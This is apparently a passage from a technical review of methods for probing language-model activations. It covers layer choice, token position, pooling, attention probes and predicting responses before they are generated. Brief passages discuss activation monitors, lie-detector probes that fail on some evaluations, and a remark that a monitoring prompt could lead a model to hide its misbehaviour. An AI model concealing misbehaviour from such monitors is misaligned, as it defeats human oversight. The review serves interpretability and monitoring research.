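The random activations made the predictions worse, probably because they added thousands of mostly useless inputs to a small dataset. Sun and Kazakov attribute the full gap of 0.131 between the two models to training, but part of that gap comes from the harm done by the random activations. The 0.078 is therefore a safer measure of what the trained activations add.

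A surface-text decoder is a classifier that receives features of the text but no activations. This control was especially important here because Sun and Kazakov defined their labels by text overlap, counting one call as dependent on another if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier output reappeared in the later call's arguments. Their decoder used 36 features covering shared character or word sequences, tool names and position. It scored 0.830, which gave it about nine tenths of the probe's margin over chance. The probe's remaining lead of 0.039 had a paired 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.063, so it is probably real, but a stronger text classifier might close it.

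Khatri reports no surface-text control, which would be useful for spam detection. The review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives average lengths in this collection of 139 characters for spam and 71 for legitimate messages, so a classifier that only counted characters might beat the majority rule. A classifier that counted words would show how much of the 98.1% accuracy at the prompt can be reached without a language model.

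### Probing the input embedding

A researcher can also train a probe on the input embeddings, which are the activations before the first block and are often called layer 0. If this probe succeeds, success at later layers does not show that the model computed the property.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, showed that a probe on Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 blocks, can predict sentiment by using similarities between word embeddings. He placed positive and negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates, averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, and trained a linear probe at every layer. The layer 0 probe classified all 48 test prompts correctly, although none of the test adjectives had appeared in training. The shortcut still worked because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings.

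Leung then chose a label that no single word could give away. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe on averaged embeddings in effect adds up one score per word. Let w and t be the scores of prompts with "wonderful" and "terrible", and n the amount that "not" adds. The probe would need

w > 0 and t + n > 0, but also t < 0 and w + n < 0.

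Adding the first pair gives w + t + n > 0, and adding the second gives w + t + n < 0, so no choice of scores works.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the negation label (%) | 50 | 59 | 64 | 56 | 73 | 88 | 97 | 98 | 100 |

Accuracy rose from chance to 100% at layer 8 and stayed at 100% in later layers. By then, the blocks had combined the adjective with the negation in a form that a linear probe could decode. Leung cautions that this shows where the label becomes decodable but doesn't identify which parts of the model compute it.

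The overall rise in accuracy is much larger than sampling error, but the smaller differences between layers are not. With 64 test prompts, the standard error near 60% accuracy is about 6 points, so the dip at layer 3 may be noise. At 100% accuracy, the standard error formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. A probe that gets all n prompts right could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n, or 5% here.

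Leung's shuffled-label control also looks unstable. For the simple sentiment label, he reports a selectivity of 0.73 at layer 3. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the shuffled probe must have scored 0.27 or less on a balanced test set, well below chance. The prompts share templates and similar adjectives, so a probe trained on shuffled labels can get many of them wrong at once. Averaging over many shuffles would have given a more reliable figure.

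Sun and Kazakov's embedding result is harder to interpret. Their layer-0 probe had an AUROC of 0.205, meaning that it ranked most pairs backwards. They reverse the ranking to get 0.795 and conclude that the embeddings already carry information about the dependencies. That may be true, but they reversed the ranking after seeing the test results, and the probe as trained did worse than chance.

When a probe reads only one token, averaging the embeddings of all the prompt tokens, as Leung did, gives a fairer control than using that token's embedding alone. The last prompt token in a film review is often a full stop, so a probe on its embedding would fail even if the words of the review gave the sentiment away. Khatri's shallowest probes can't replace this control. He notes that the activation after block 3 still mostly reflects the current token, but three attention steps have already brought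 in information from the rest of the review.

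## Choosing the layer

A probe's accuracy is usually low in the first few blocks, rises over the next ones and then levels off. In some models it falls near the end. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) gives the standard account of this pattern, in which early layers hold mostly surface features of the words, intermediate layers support syntax, and later layers carry more information about meaning and the task. It adds that the pattern varies with the architecture and the method of analysis.

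In the first few blocks, the residual stream is close to the token's embedding, so it mostly encodes which token is at that position. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* by training linear probes to predict the input token from its activation. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the model. A probe on the full stop at the end of a film review therefore depends on information that attention has moved there from the other words, which takes several blocks.

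Late blocks have to prepare the next token. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked for signs of this preparation in Gemma-3-4B using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a large set of features with only a few active at once. Few features were tied to the next token's content until about layers 15 to 17. The number was about 1,500 at layer 17 and rose to about 3,500 at layer 24, then stayed constant. The preparation therefore seems to begin about halfway through the model.

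But preparing the next token doesn't have to erase information about the label, since each block adds its output to the residual stream. Probe accuracy falls only if later blocks cancel that information or make it harder to separate from the rest. The standard account therefore predicts that accuracy rises in the early layers, but it is compatible with either a plateau or a decline in the final ones.

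Accuracy can dip in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues also tested sentence embeddings from every layer on a set of classification tasks. Scores rose from the early layers, dipped at around 40–60% of the model's depth, and recovered near the top. Token identity also became easier to decode again after the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues warn against treating depth as a steady progression from words to meaning.

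### Khatri's sentiment accuracy at four depths

Khatri reports sentiment accuracy by depth in two forms, once for the last prompt token and once averaged over all four token positions. Since the four positions have equal numbers of probes, the two figures give the average over generated tokens 5, 10 and 20:

generated average = (4 × average over all positions − prompt accuracy) / 3

For block 3, this is (4 × 71.0 − 75.1) / 3 = 69.6%.

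| Block | Prompt (%) | All four positions (%) | Generated tokens, derived (%) | Fall from prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 75.1 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 5.5 |
| Middle, three-quarter and last blocks | 89.7–90.0 | 83.1–84.7 | 80.8–83.0 | 6.7–9.2 |

Accuracy falls at every block Khatri probed. The deeper blocks lose more percentage points, but they also start further above the 50% baseline. Block 3 loses 22% of its margin over that baseline and the deeper blocks lose 17–23% of theirs, so probing a different block does not avoid the decline.

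Khatri's published prompt averages include block 3, which lowers them to about 4 points below the accuracy of the deeper blocks. An accuracy of 90% on this dataset from a middle layer therefore only matches his probes at those deeper blocks.

The choice among the deeper blocks matters more for generated tokens, where their averages differ by about 2 points, than at the prompt, where they are almost tied. Khatri gives ranges without saying which blocks scored highest and lowest, so the best block for generated tokens is unknown.

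He gives no figures by depth for spam, but his averages let us calculate a minimum for block 3. Qwen3-8B's MLP-1 probes average 99.3% at the prompt across four blocks. If the three deeper blocks all scored 100%, block 3 scored 4 × 99.3 − 300 = 97.2%, and if they scored less, it scored more. Spam is therefore almost fully decodable after three blocks, at least with an MLP, probably because spam messages contain words and numbers that give them away.

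### Sentiment and emotion in Llama models

Khatri's grid has no layers between block 3 and the middle of the model, so it can't show where the rise happens. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed every layer of three instruction-tuned Llama models. They used three sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and the Emotion dataset, labelled with joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of turning a text's activations into one vector. One way used only the last token's activations, and the others pooled the activations of all the tokens, for example by averaging them.

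The table shows which layer had the best last-token probe, with that probe's accuracy in brackets. Di Palma and colleagues number layers from 0.

| Model | Blocks | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8 (93.5%) | 8 (90.1%) | 8 (87.9%) | 7 (68.3%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 13 (95.2%) | 13 (91.8%) | 13 (89.5%) | 4 (69.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 (95.3%) | 11 (92.7%) | 14 (91.8%) | 4 (68.9%) |

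Positive and negative sentiment peaks near the middle in all three models. Emotion peaks much earlier in the two larger ones.

These peaks are partly a result of reading only the last token. When the probe read the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens, joined into one vector, the best layer for SST-2 on the 8B model was layer 3, with 96.05% accuracy. Layer 14 scored 95.99%, a difference of one sentence out of 1,821 in the test set. For emotion on the same model, the best pooled probe was at layer 0, the output of the first block, with 86.9%. This is probably because pooling includes the emotional words directly, while a last-token probe relies on attention to carry their information to the last token. A peak at the first block also suggests that single words often reveal the emotion, which could be tested with a word-counting classifier.

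The mid-layer peak for sentiment is hard to reconcile with the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found at 40–60% depth, since both studies included Llama 3.2 models. Rizwan and colleagues averaged over many classification tasks, so dips on other tasks could hide a peak for sentiment. Accuracy for a new label may not follow either curve.

### Do harder labels appear deeper?

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models represent simpler concepts in earlier layers and more complex ones in deeper layers. Jin, Yu and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on nine yes-or-no datasets. Probes for whether a city was in the stated country became accurate in early layers. Accuracy on sentiment and sarcasm levelled off at intermediate layers. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated reasoning steps,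 accuracy did not reliably exceed 70%, and it declined after peaking in the middle layers. Larger models in a family tended to reach their plateau at a smaller fraction of their depth.

The evidence for a general rule is weaker than this suggests. Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy partly because probes succeeded on it in early layers, which makes the claim somewhat circular. They also measured difficulty independently, by prompting three models for the answers, and the two measures don't always agree. CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, was the second hardest of the nine datasets for the prompted models, at 65% accuracy, but its probe accuracy was stable from the early layers.

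Their formula for where a curve levels off also has a problem. It picks the deepest layer at which accuracy changed by less than 3% from the layer before, which is the last layer on any curve that ends in a plateau. The values they plot vary between datasets, so they presumably computed something else.

The best layer for a probe may depend more on how closely the label is tied to individual words than on how difficult the task is. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed every layer of two older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, for bias that shows mostly in particular words. Layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. The last layer was never best, and its AUROC was 0.9 to 6.0 points lower than the best layer's. On an easier version of the task, AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

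Differences between models add to the uncertainty. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognize which of 16 task categories a prompt belonged to. Probe accuracy dropped in the late layers of Mistral-7B, which Bouwens treats as a difference between architectures. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others. Recognizing a logic problem is much easier than solving one, so this doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues.

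The study uses only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Comparing the order of 16 categories between two models gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.65 or higher, so the study could easily miss weaker agreement. The order also depends on preprocessing. Bouwens standardized the activations by default, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and 0.101 with the ranking after scaling each activation to the same length. He therefore compares only early, middle and late stages, which seems right because the exact layers depend as much on the probing setup as on the model.

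### Using all the layers

A researcher can avoid choosing a layer by giving the probe activations from all of them. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much is Left?* to predict how many tokens remained in a model's response. They joined the activations from every layer at one token into a single vector, and the probe took a weighted sum of its entries. They measured error as the average number of tokens by which the prediction was off.

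For one model, Qwen3-4B, they also trained a separate probe at each layer on answers to grade-school maths problems. The error was high in early layers, fell mostly in the middle third, and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The probe on all layers had a lower error than every single-layer probe. It also did much better than the probe on the embeddings, so the current token alone doesn't explain the result.

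An all-layers probe can match any single-layer probe by giving the other layers zero weight, so it can always fit the training data at least as well. Better performance on new data is more informative because the extra inputs also make overfitting easier. The result suggests that useful information about length is spread over several layers, although the sweep covers only one model and dataset.

Using every layer as input makes the probe much larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding and 32 blocks give 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 inputs. Merzouk and colleagues trained on activations from every token of thousands of responses, and their probe did far better than probes trained on shuffled targets. Rotten Tomatoes has only 8,530 training sentences, and each gives one training example at a given token position. With nearly 16 times as many inputs as examples, a linear probe could almost certainly fit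 any set of training labels perfectly, even random ones. A strong L2 penalty, or using a few well-spaced layers instead of all 33, would reduce the risk of overfitting.

The same study shows why a layer that suits reading may not suit steering. Merzouk and colleagues added each layer's part of the probe direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations. At layer 24, varying the strength of the addition changed the typical response length smoothly, from 0.65 to 1.21 times normal. At layer 16, even a fairly small addition in the direction of longer answers made 67% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit.

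### Why the best layer looks better than it is

The best score in any search is partly luck, so reporting the highest test accuracy across layers overstates how good the probe is. The size of this bias can be estimated. Suppose k layers are equally accurate, each score has standard error SE, and the errors of any two layers have correlation r. The winning score will be too high by about

SE × √(1 − r) × m(k)

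where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.6 for 12 layers and 2.1 for 32. The correlation reduces the bias because a test set that happens to be easy raises all the scores together and doesn't favour any layer.

At 90% accuracy on 1,066 sentences, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. If 32 layers were equally good, the best score would be 1.9 points too high with independent errors, or about 1 point too high with an assumed correlation of 0.7 between the layers' errors. In practice some layers are clearly worse than others, so the bias is usually smaller.

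Measurements on language models are consistent with this. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that the peak accuracy over twelve layers differed from the accuracy of layers chosen on separate data by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers were nearly tied in every model tested. When true accuracy varies this little between layers, choosing a slightly wrong layer lowers it only slightly.

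The bias can be much larger elsewhere. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models trained on recordings of brain activity, found that choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because it was chosen on the test set. The same bias can arise with language models wherever scores are noisy.

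Di Palma and colleagues' results could have this bias. They list training and test sets but no validation set, and they report the best test accuracies. With 32 layers, six pooling methods and twelve classifiers, the 8B model has up to 2,304 candidate probes per dataset. The general mid-layer pattern recurs across datasets and models, so luck is unlikely to explain it, but the top accuracies are probably a little too high.

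### A selection procedure

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the token position and train one probe per layer on the training texts.
2. Score every probe on validation texts, or by cross-validation within the training set.
3. Find the plateau, meaning the run of neighbouring layers that score about as well as the best one, and choose a layer from it.
4. Test that layer's probe once on the test texts and report the result.
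5. Repeat the sweep for each new model and each new token position.

A plateau is preferable to a lone peak, which is more likely to be due to chance. Activations at adjacent layers differ only by what one block added, so true accuracy should rarely jump at one layer and drop back at the next. A simple rule is to choose the earliest layer whose validation score is within one standard error of the best, provided its neighbours score about the same.

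Choosing the earliest layer can also save computation, because the model can stop running at that layer if only a label is needed. Di Palma and colleagues did this for emotion classification, where the first block was enough, and cut the 8B model to 743 million parameters. Stopping early doesn't save computation when a monitor runs on a model that has to produce an answer anyway.

Two recent studies use similar rules. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) chooses a layer for each model on validation data and breaks exact ties in favour of the earlier one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, using only training data. It runs the sweep with a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the difference between the two classes' mean activations. This probe needs no iterative training, so sweeping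 all 32 layers takes little compute. The study also plots a logistic regression curve, which is a sensible check because the best layer may differ between probe types.

Models being compared should each have the same number of candidate layers. *Character Information in Language Models* initially probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances of scoring well by chance. It then switched to twelve evenly spaced layers per model.

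A layer that works well on validation data may work poorly on other data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) ran a validation sweep for several lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 blocks. The sweep selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, which were then weak or close to chance on most of the study's evaluations. Layers 22 and 36 were then chosen using role-play examples, but this didn't fully fix the problem, as the layer-36 probe scored 0.956 on one evaluation and 0.000 on another. The validation texts should therefore resemble the texts the probe will be used on, and an unusually early layer is a reason to check whether the probe has learned something about the wording.

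## Choosing the token position

The best token to probe depends mostly on what the label describes. An input label describes the text the model receives, such as whether a review is positive. A response label describes text the model has not produced yet, such as how long its answer will be. A generated-text label describes what the model has produced so far, such as whether it has made a false claim.

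The best token position for a probe may depend on whether it is trained to predict an input label or a response label. If a user asks a model whether a review is positive, the review's sentiment is an input label and the model's verdict is a response label. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ whenever the model gets the review wrong.

When a label describes a passage in the input, the earliest position where a probe can work in every case is the end of that passage, because attention is causal. The model may not copy the label into the activations of later tokens. When a label describes the response, a probe applied before the response is generated can use only information in the activations that predicts it. The label can also change partway through the response, for example when an answer is accurate for three sentences and wrong in the fourth.

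### Content tokens and chat-template tokens

After the user's last word, a chat model's template adds a marker that closes the user's turn, followed by a few tokens that open the model's turn, including a role name such as "assistant" and a newline. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information about the user's text that a probe finds there must have arrived through attention.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared probes at two token positions. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a question followed by an answer focused on either immediate needs or the long term, such as an organization firefighting or building its culture. They then used a logistic regression on the model's activations to predict which kind of answer the prompt contained. Its accuracy at the best layer was about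 93% on a template token, the newline at the end of the prompt. Accuracy rose to 99.2% on a content token, the last token of the answer.

The dataset had 300 pairs of prompts, and 20% of the prompts were used for testing, so the test set had only 120. An accuracy of 99.2% is 119 correct and 93% is about 112, so the improvement is about seven prompts. If the new position fixed seven errors and introduced none, McNemar's test gives p = 0.016. If it fixed eight and introduced one, p = 0.04. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

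The steering vector that Rios-Sialer and colleagues built from these activations also grew in length from 2.62 to 30.30. They call the earlier vector essentially noise. That seems too strong, because a probe reached 93% at the newline, so the activations there must have held a good deal of information about the answer.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that token position hardly mattered. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between many pairs of tasks, then fitted a number to each task for how strongly the model preferred it. A linear probe predicted this number from the model's activations on a prompt containing only that task. Because the target is a number, they scored the probe by the correlation between its predictions and the fitted values.

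On Gemma, probes on the marker that ends the user's turn, the role name and the final newline had correlations within 0.01 of one another. On Qwen, probes on the role name and the newline did slightly better than probes on the end-of-turn marker. Averaging the activations of the task's own tokens was visibly worse, though this was tested only on Gemma.

These results are compatible, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Gilg and colleagues compared template tokens with one another and with an average over the task, but did not test the last token of the task by itself. Their near-tie therefore shows that one template token is about as good as another for their label, but it does not show whether a content token would be better.

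The labels also differ. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the label can be read from the words of the answer, and the model isn't asked about time frames. It can write its reply without moving this information to the final newline. How much a model prefers a task isn't stated in the task. The model has to infer it from the whole request, and it is relevant to what the model does next, including whether it refuses, so it makes sense for this information to collect where the user's turn ends.

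Gilg and colleagues have causal evidence that Gemma stores its choice between two tasks at the end-of-turn token. They ran each prompt with the tasks in both orders and copied the end-of-turn activations from one run into the other. Copying them at all layers at once reversed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Copying them at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. The model therefore seems to finish reading the choice from this token by layer 35. A probe can still decode the preference in later layers, even though changing it there no longer affects the choice.

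Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked at a response label in the same model: its choice between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. They plotted the model's activations at each template token along the two main directions of variation. The prompts that led to each choice overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but were cleanly separated at the role name. This suggests that the model's own choice becomes easy to read a few tokens later than a property of the text does.

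But a probe might still work at the end-of-turn marker, because the plots show only two directions of an activation with 2,560 entries, and a probe can use the rest. In the same paper, plots of this kind showed no separation for the immediate versus long-term label, yet a linear probe reached 99.2% accuracy on it.

For an input label in a chat prompt, the last content token is a sensible first choice, and the template tokens are alternatives to test on validation data. With raw text, such as Khatri's, the last content token is the last prompt token.

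### Adding a question after the text

A researcher can also add a question about the text and probe the last token before the model answers, which is called prompted probing. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, did this with a version of GPT-4o. For instance, they followed a passage with a yes-or-no question about whether it contained violence. The model has to produce its answer from the last token's activation, so it has to move the relevant information to that position.

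The question turns a label for the input into something close to a label for the model's response. But the probe still learns from the true labels, so it can be right when the model's answer is wrong, provided the activation contains better information than the answer.

Tillman and Mossing compared prompted probes with ordinary last-token probes on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Prompted probes did better overall, though the gap narrowed as the training data grew. They report AUROC as curves, so the exact gains are hard to determine.

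Tillman and Mossing also compared the probes with asking the model directly and taking the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". This needs no labelled data and was a strong baseline, but with enough training examples the probes could beat it, by an especially large margin on wrong factual answers. They note that they put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason first, so the baseline could probably be stronger.

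Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one text format and tested them on another. In these tests, prompted probes generalized at least as well as ordinary last-token probes that were equally accurate on the kind of data they were trained on.

The question can come after the passage only, or both before and after it. Because of causal attention, only a question placed before the passage can affect the activations of the passage itself. Asking in both places worked slightly better, but it costs much more when a monitor checks for several things. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, the question has 50, and there are ten categories to check. If each question also comes before the passage, the model has to process the passage ten times, or at least 10 × 1,050 = 10,500 tokens. If the questions come only afterward, the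 model can process the passage once and reuse its cache:

1,000 + 10 × 50 = 1,500 tokens.

This still takes more computation than ordinary probing, since the model needs another pass over at least the question. Tillman and Mossing also note that the monitoring question might prompt a model to hide its misbehaviour if it were inclined to, whereas a probe on existing activations adds nothing for the model to react to.

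### Mean, max and attention pooling

Instead of choosing one token, a researcher can combine several. Write h(t) for the activation at token t, in a text of T tokens. Mean pooling averages the activations:

v = (1/T) × Σ h(t)

Max pooling takes the largest value of each entry j over all tokens, so the entries of the result can come from different tokens:

v[j] = max over t of h(t)[j]

Attention pooling computes a weighted average with weights that depend on the activations. It learns a query vector q, scores each token by q·h(t), and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

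a(t) = softmax over t of [ q·h(t) ]

v = Σ a(t) × h(t)

Here is an invented example with three tokens, two entries per activation, and the query (0, 1), which scores tokens by their second entry alone:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Token 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Mean pooling | 2 | 1 | – |
| Max pooling | 5 | 2 | – |
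| Attention pooling | 1.31 | 1.58 | – |

All three methods have to skip padding tokens. Otherwise, the pooled vector for a short text would consist mostly of padding.

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same score as scoring every token and then averaging. Mean pooling therefore works well when many tokens carry the label and badly when only a few do. A simple model shows roughly where the boundary lies. Suppose k of the T tokens each raise the probe's score by s, the other tokens add nothing, and the score at every token has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The ratio of signal to noise is then

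one informative token: s / σ

mean of all tokens: (k·s/T) / (σ/√T) = (k/√T) × s/σ

Averaging helps only if k, the number of tokens that carry the label, is greater than √T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. In a text of 100 tokens, more than ten would have to carry the label. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because neighbouring tokens tend to share their noise, so averaging removes less of it.

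Max pooling can pick out a rare signal, but only if a high value in a single entry is meaningful by itself. Tillman and Mossing found that it was crucial for probes on sparse autoencoder features, which each tend to represent one thing, but made probes on raw activations worse. Averaging raw activations, after scaling each vector to the same length, was also substantially worse than using the last token.

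Sentiment was an exception to the benefit of max pooling sparse autoencoder features. With little training data, pooling did worse than reading the last token. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token holds most of the sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise. They cite earlier work showing that models summarize sentiment at punctuation marks and certain nouns, which would explain why the full stop at the end of a review is a good place to probe.

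### Attention probes

EleutherAI, a research group, tested attention probes on Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. These probes have several heads, each with its own query. For head k, the score at token t is

s(t, k) = q(k)·h(t) + p(k) × t

where p(k) is a learned number that makes the head favour later or earlier tokens. A softmax over the tokens turns the scores into weights a(t, k). The probe's output is

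Σ over k and t of a(t, k) × [ v(k)·h(t) ]

where v(k) is a weight vector that works like the weights of a linear probe.

Mean and last-token probes are both special cases of an attention probe with a single head. If q and p are zero, every token gets the same weight. If p is very large, the last token gets nearly all the weight. An attention probe should therefore be able to match whichever of the two suits a dataset better.

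In practice this was only partly true. EleutherAI tested probes on two groups of datasets. On the first group, which included topic classification, bank customers' questions and product reviews, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes on these datasets, while those with one head had mixed results. On the second group, taken from earlier work on what individual neurons respond to, last-token probes generally beat mean probes, and eight-head attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes.

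The attention probe could have represented the last-token probe exactly, so this last result must come from training. Either the optimizer did not find that solution or the extra parameters led to overfitting. EleutherAI also used different optimizers, AdamW for the attention probes and LBFGS for the simpler ones. LBFGS made mean probes more accurate than AdamW did, and the eight-head probes beat the AdamW-trained mean probes on every dataset in the first group. Differences in accuracy between pooling methods therefore partly reflect how well each probe was trained.

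Neither the last token nor the mean over tokens is a safe default. An earlier study that EleutherAI cites found that last-token probes did worse than every method of combining tokens, but EleutherAI found a group of datasets where they beat probes on the mean. Training both kinds of probe takes little extra time once the activations are saved.

### Learning where to look across tokens and layers

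Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built a probe that uses every token at every layer. It first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines these layer vectors into one for a linear classifier. They compared three ways of combining vectors: direct pooling by the mean or maximum, a scoring gate that learns one weight vector for each layer, and multi-head self-attention, in which tokens also exchange information inside the probe.

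The table gives their results on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. ToxicChat and WildGuardMix are collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Their scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (F1, %) | 73.53 | 80.49 | 84.51 |
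| WildGuardMix (F1, %) | 82.84 | 85.98 | 88.55 |
| IMDB sentiment (%) | 94.07 | 95.05 | 95.15 |
| SST-2 sentiment (%) | 92.29 | 94.42 | 95.39 |
| Emotion, six classes (%) | 69.18 | 84.58 | 87.68 |
| Trainable parameters | a few thousand | about 0.1 million | about 35 million |

The ranking is the same on every task, and it also held on ToxicChat for two larger models. It held again when Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, with F1 scores of 53.33, 64.81 and 72.88. The more complex probes are therefore not just fitting quirks of one dataset.

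It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing better tokens. Direct pooling is a weak baseline because it combines all the layers as well as all the tokens. It scored 69.18% on Emotion, while Meyoyan and Del Corro's comparison table lists 82.20% for Di Palma and colleagues' best single-layer classifier on the same model. Much of the gate's lead on that task could come from giving poor layers less weight.

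On SST-2, whose texts are short, Di Palma and colleagues' best last-token probe for this model came within a fraction of a point of the 35-million-parameter self-attention probe, which uses all the tokens and layers. The self-attention probe's lead was about 3 points on IMDB, where the reviews are much longer, and about 18 points on Emotion. The true gains may be slightly larger, because each last-token score is the best of many on the test data and is therefore biased upward.

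The scoring gate is also less selective than its name suggests. Its score for each token is tanh(w·h(t)), which always lies between −1 and 1. The largest weight it can give to one token out of T is therefore

e² / (e² + T − 1)

With 100 tokens, the gate can give any one token at most about 7% of the total weight, compared with 1% under plain averaging. EleutherAI's attention probe has no such limit.

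These probes add some delay. In a test where the model produced one token per prompt, each prompt took 26.4 milliseconds without a probe, 30.9 with the scoring gate and 40.3 with self-attention. Running a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters before the main model brought the total to 123.2 milliseconds.

### Labels that describe the coming response

For a response label, the last prompt token is the natural starting point, because the model uses its activation to begin the response.

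Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of a response can be predicted from the prompt. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their four base versions. Each model generated responses by greedy decoding, and MLP probes with one hidden layer predicted six properties of these responses from the prompt's activations:

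- the response's length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which multiple-choice option it would pick after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes did better than chance on all six. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another dataset for the same task, though less accurately.

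Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning, but a probe could predict an answer's length or correctness by detecting the type of question, since some types call for longer answers or are harder than others. A classifier trained only on the prompt's text would help to separate these explanations. The choice of animal is better evidence for planning because many different animals would suit most story openings, though a story's setting can still make some more likely than others.

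In Dong and colleagues' experiments, probes predicted the length of a model's answer much better than the model did when asked. Base models' estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true length, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better.

Probe accuracy for the choice of animal and the correctness of answers started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again toward the end. The researchers suggest that the model represents an overall plan at first, then mainly the next few words, and then the plan again as the deciding point approaches.

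The dip in the middle may simply come from reusing probes. Dong and colleagues describe applying probes they had already trained, apparently on the prompt's activations, instead of training a new probe at each position. A reused probe can fail in the middle of a response because the information has moved to a different direction, even if a new probe could still find it. Khatri trained a separate probe for each position, so this can't explain the drops in accuracy he found. The rise at the end is easier to explain, because the words just before the animal's name often narrow down which animal is coming.

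### Answers during a chain of thought

*Reasoning Theater* gives a more striking example of how much the choice of tokens can matter. It predicted reasoning models' final multiple-choice answers while the models were still reasoning. Its best attention probes, which could use all the tokens up to the current one, averaged 87.98% accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. That average covers every position in the reasoning, so the answer must often have been decodable early. Linear probes that read a single token reached at most 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing.

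The answer was therefore present somewhere in the activations but usually not at the current token. This fits with how attention works, because later tokens can retrieve information cached at an earlier token, and the model doesn't have to represent it again at each one. A researcher who had tried only single-token linear probes might have concluded that the model had not settled on an answer.

The attention probe might have worked out the answer itself from the question, so *Reasoning Theater* includes a check in which the model had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. On MMLU, these forced answers also matched the final answer well above chance from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, both the probes and the forced answers started low and improved gradually. Whether the answer can be decoded early therefore depends on how hard the question is for the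 model.

The probes' confidence was accurate enough to use for stopping a model's reasoning early. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 33% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

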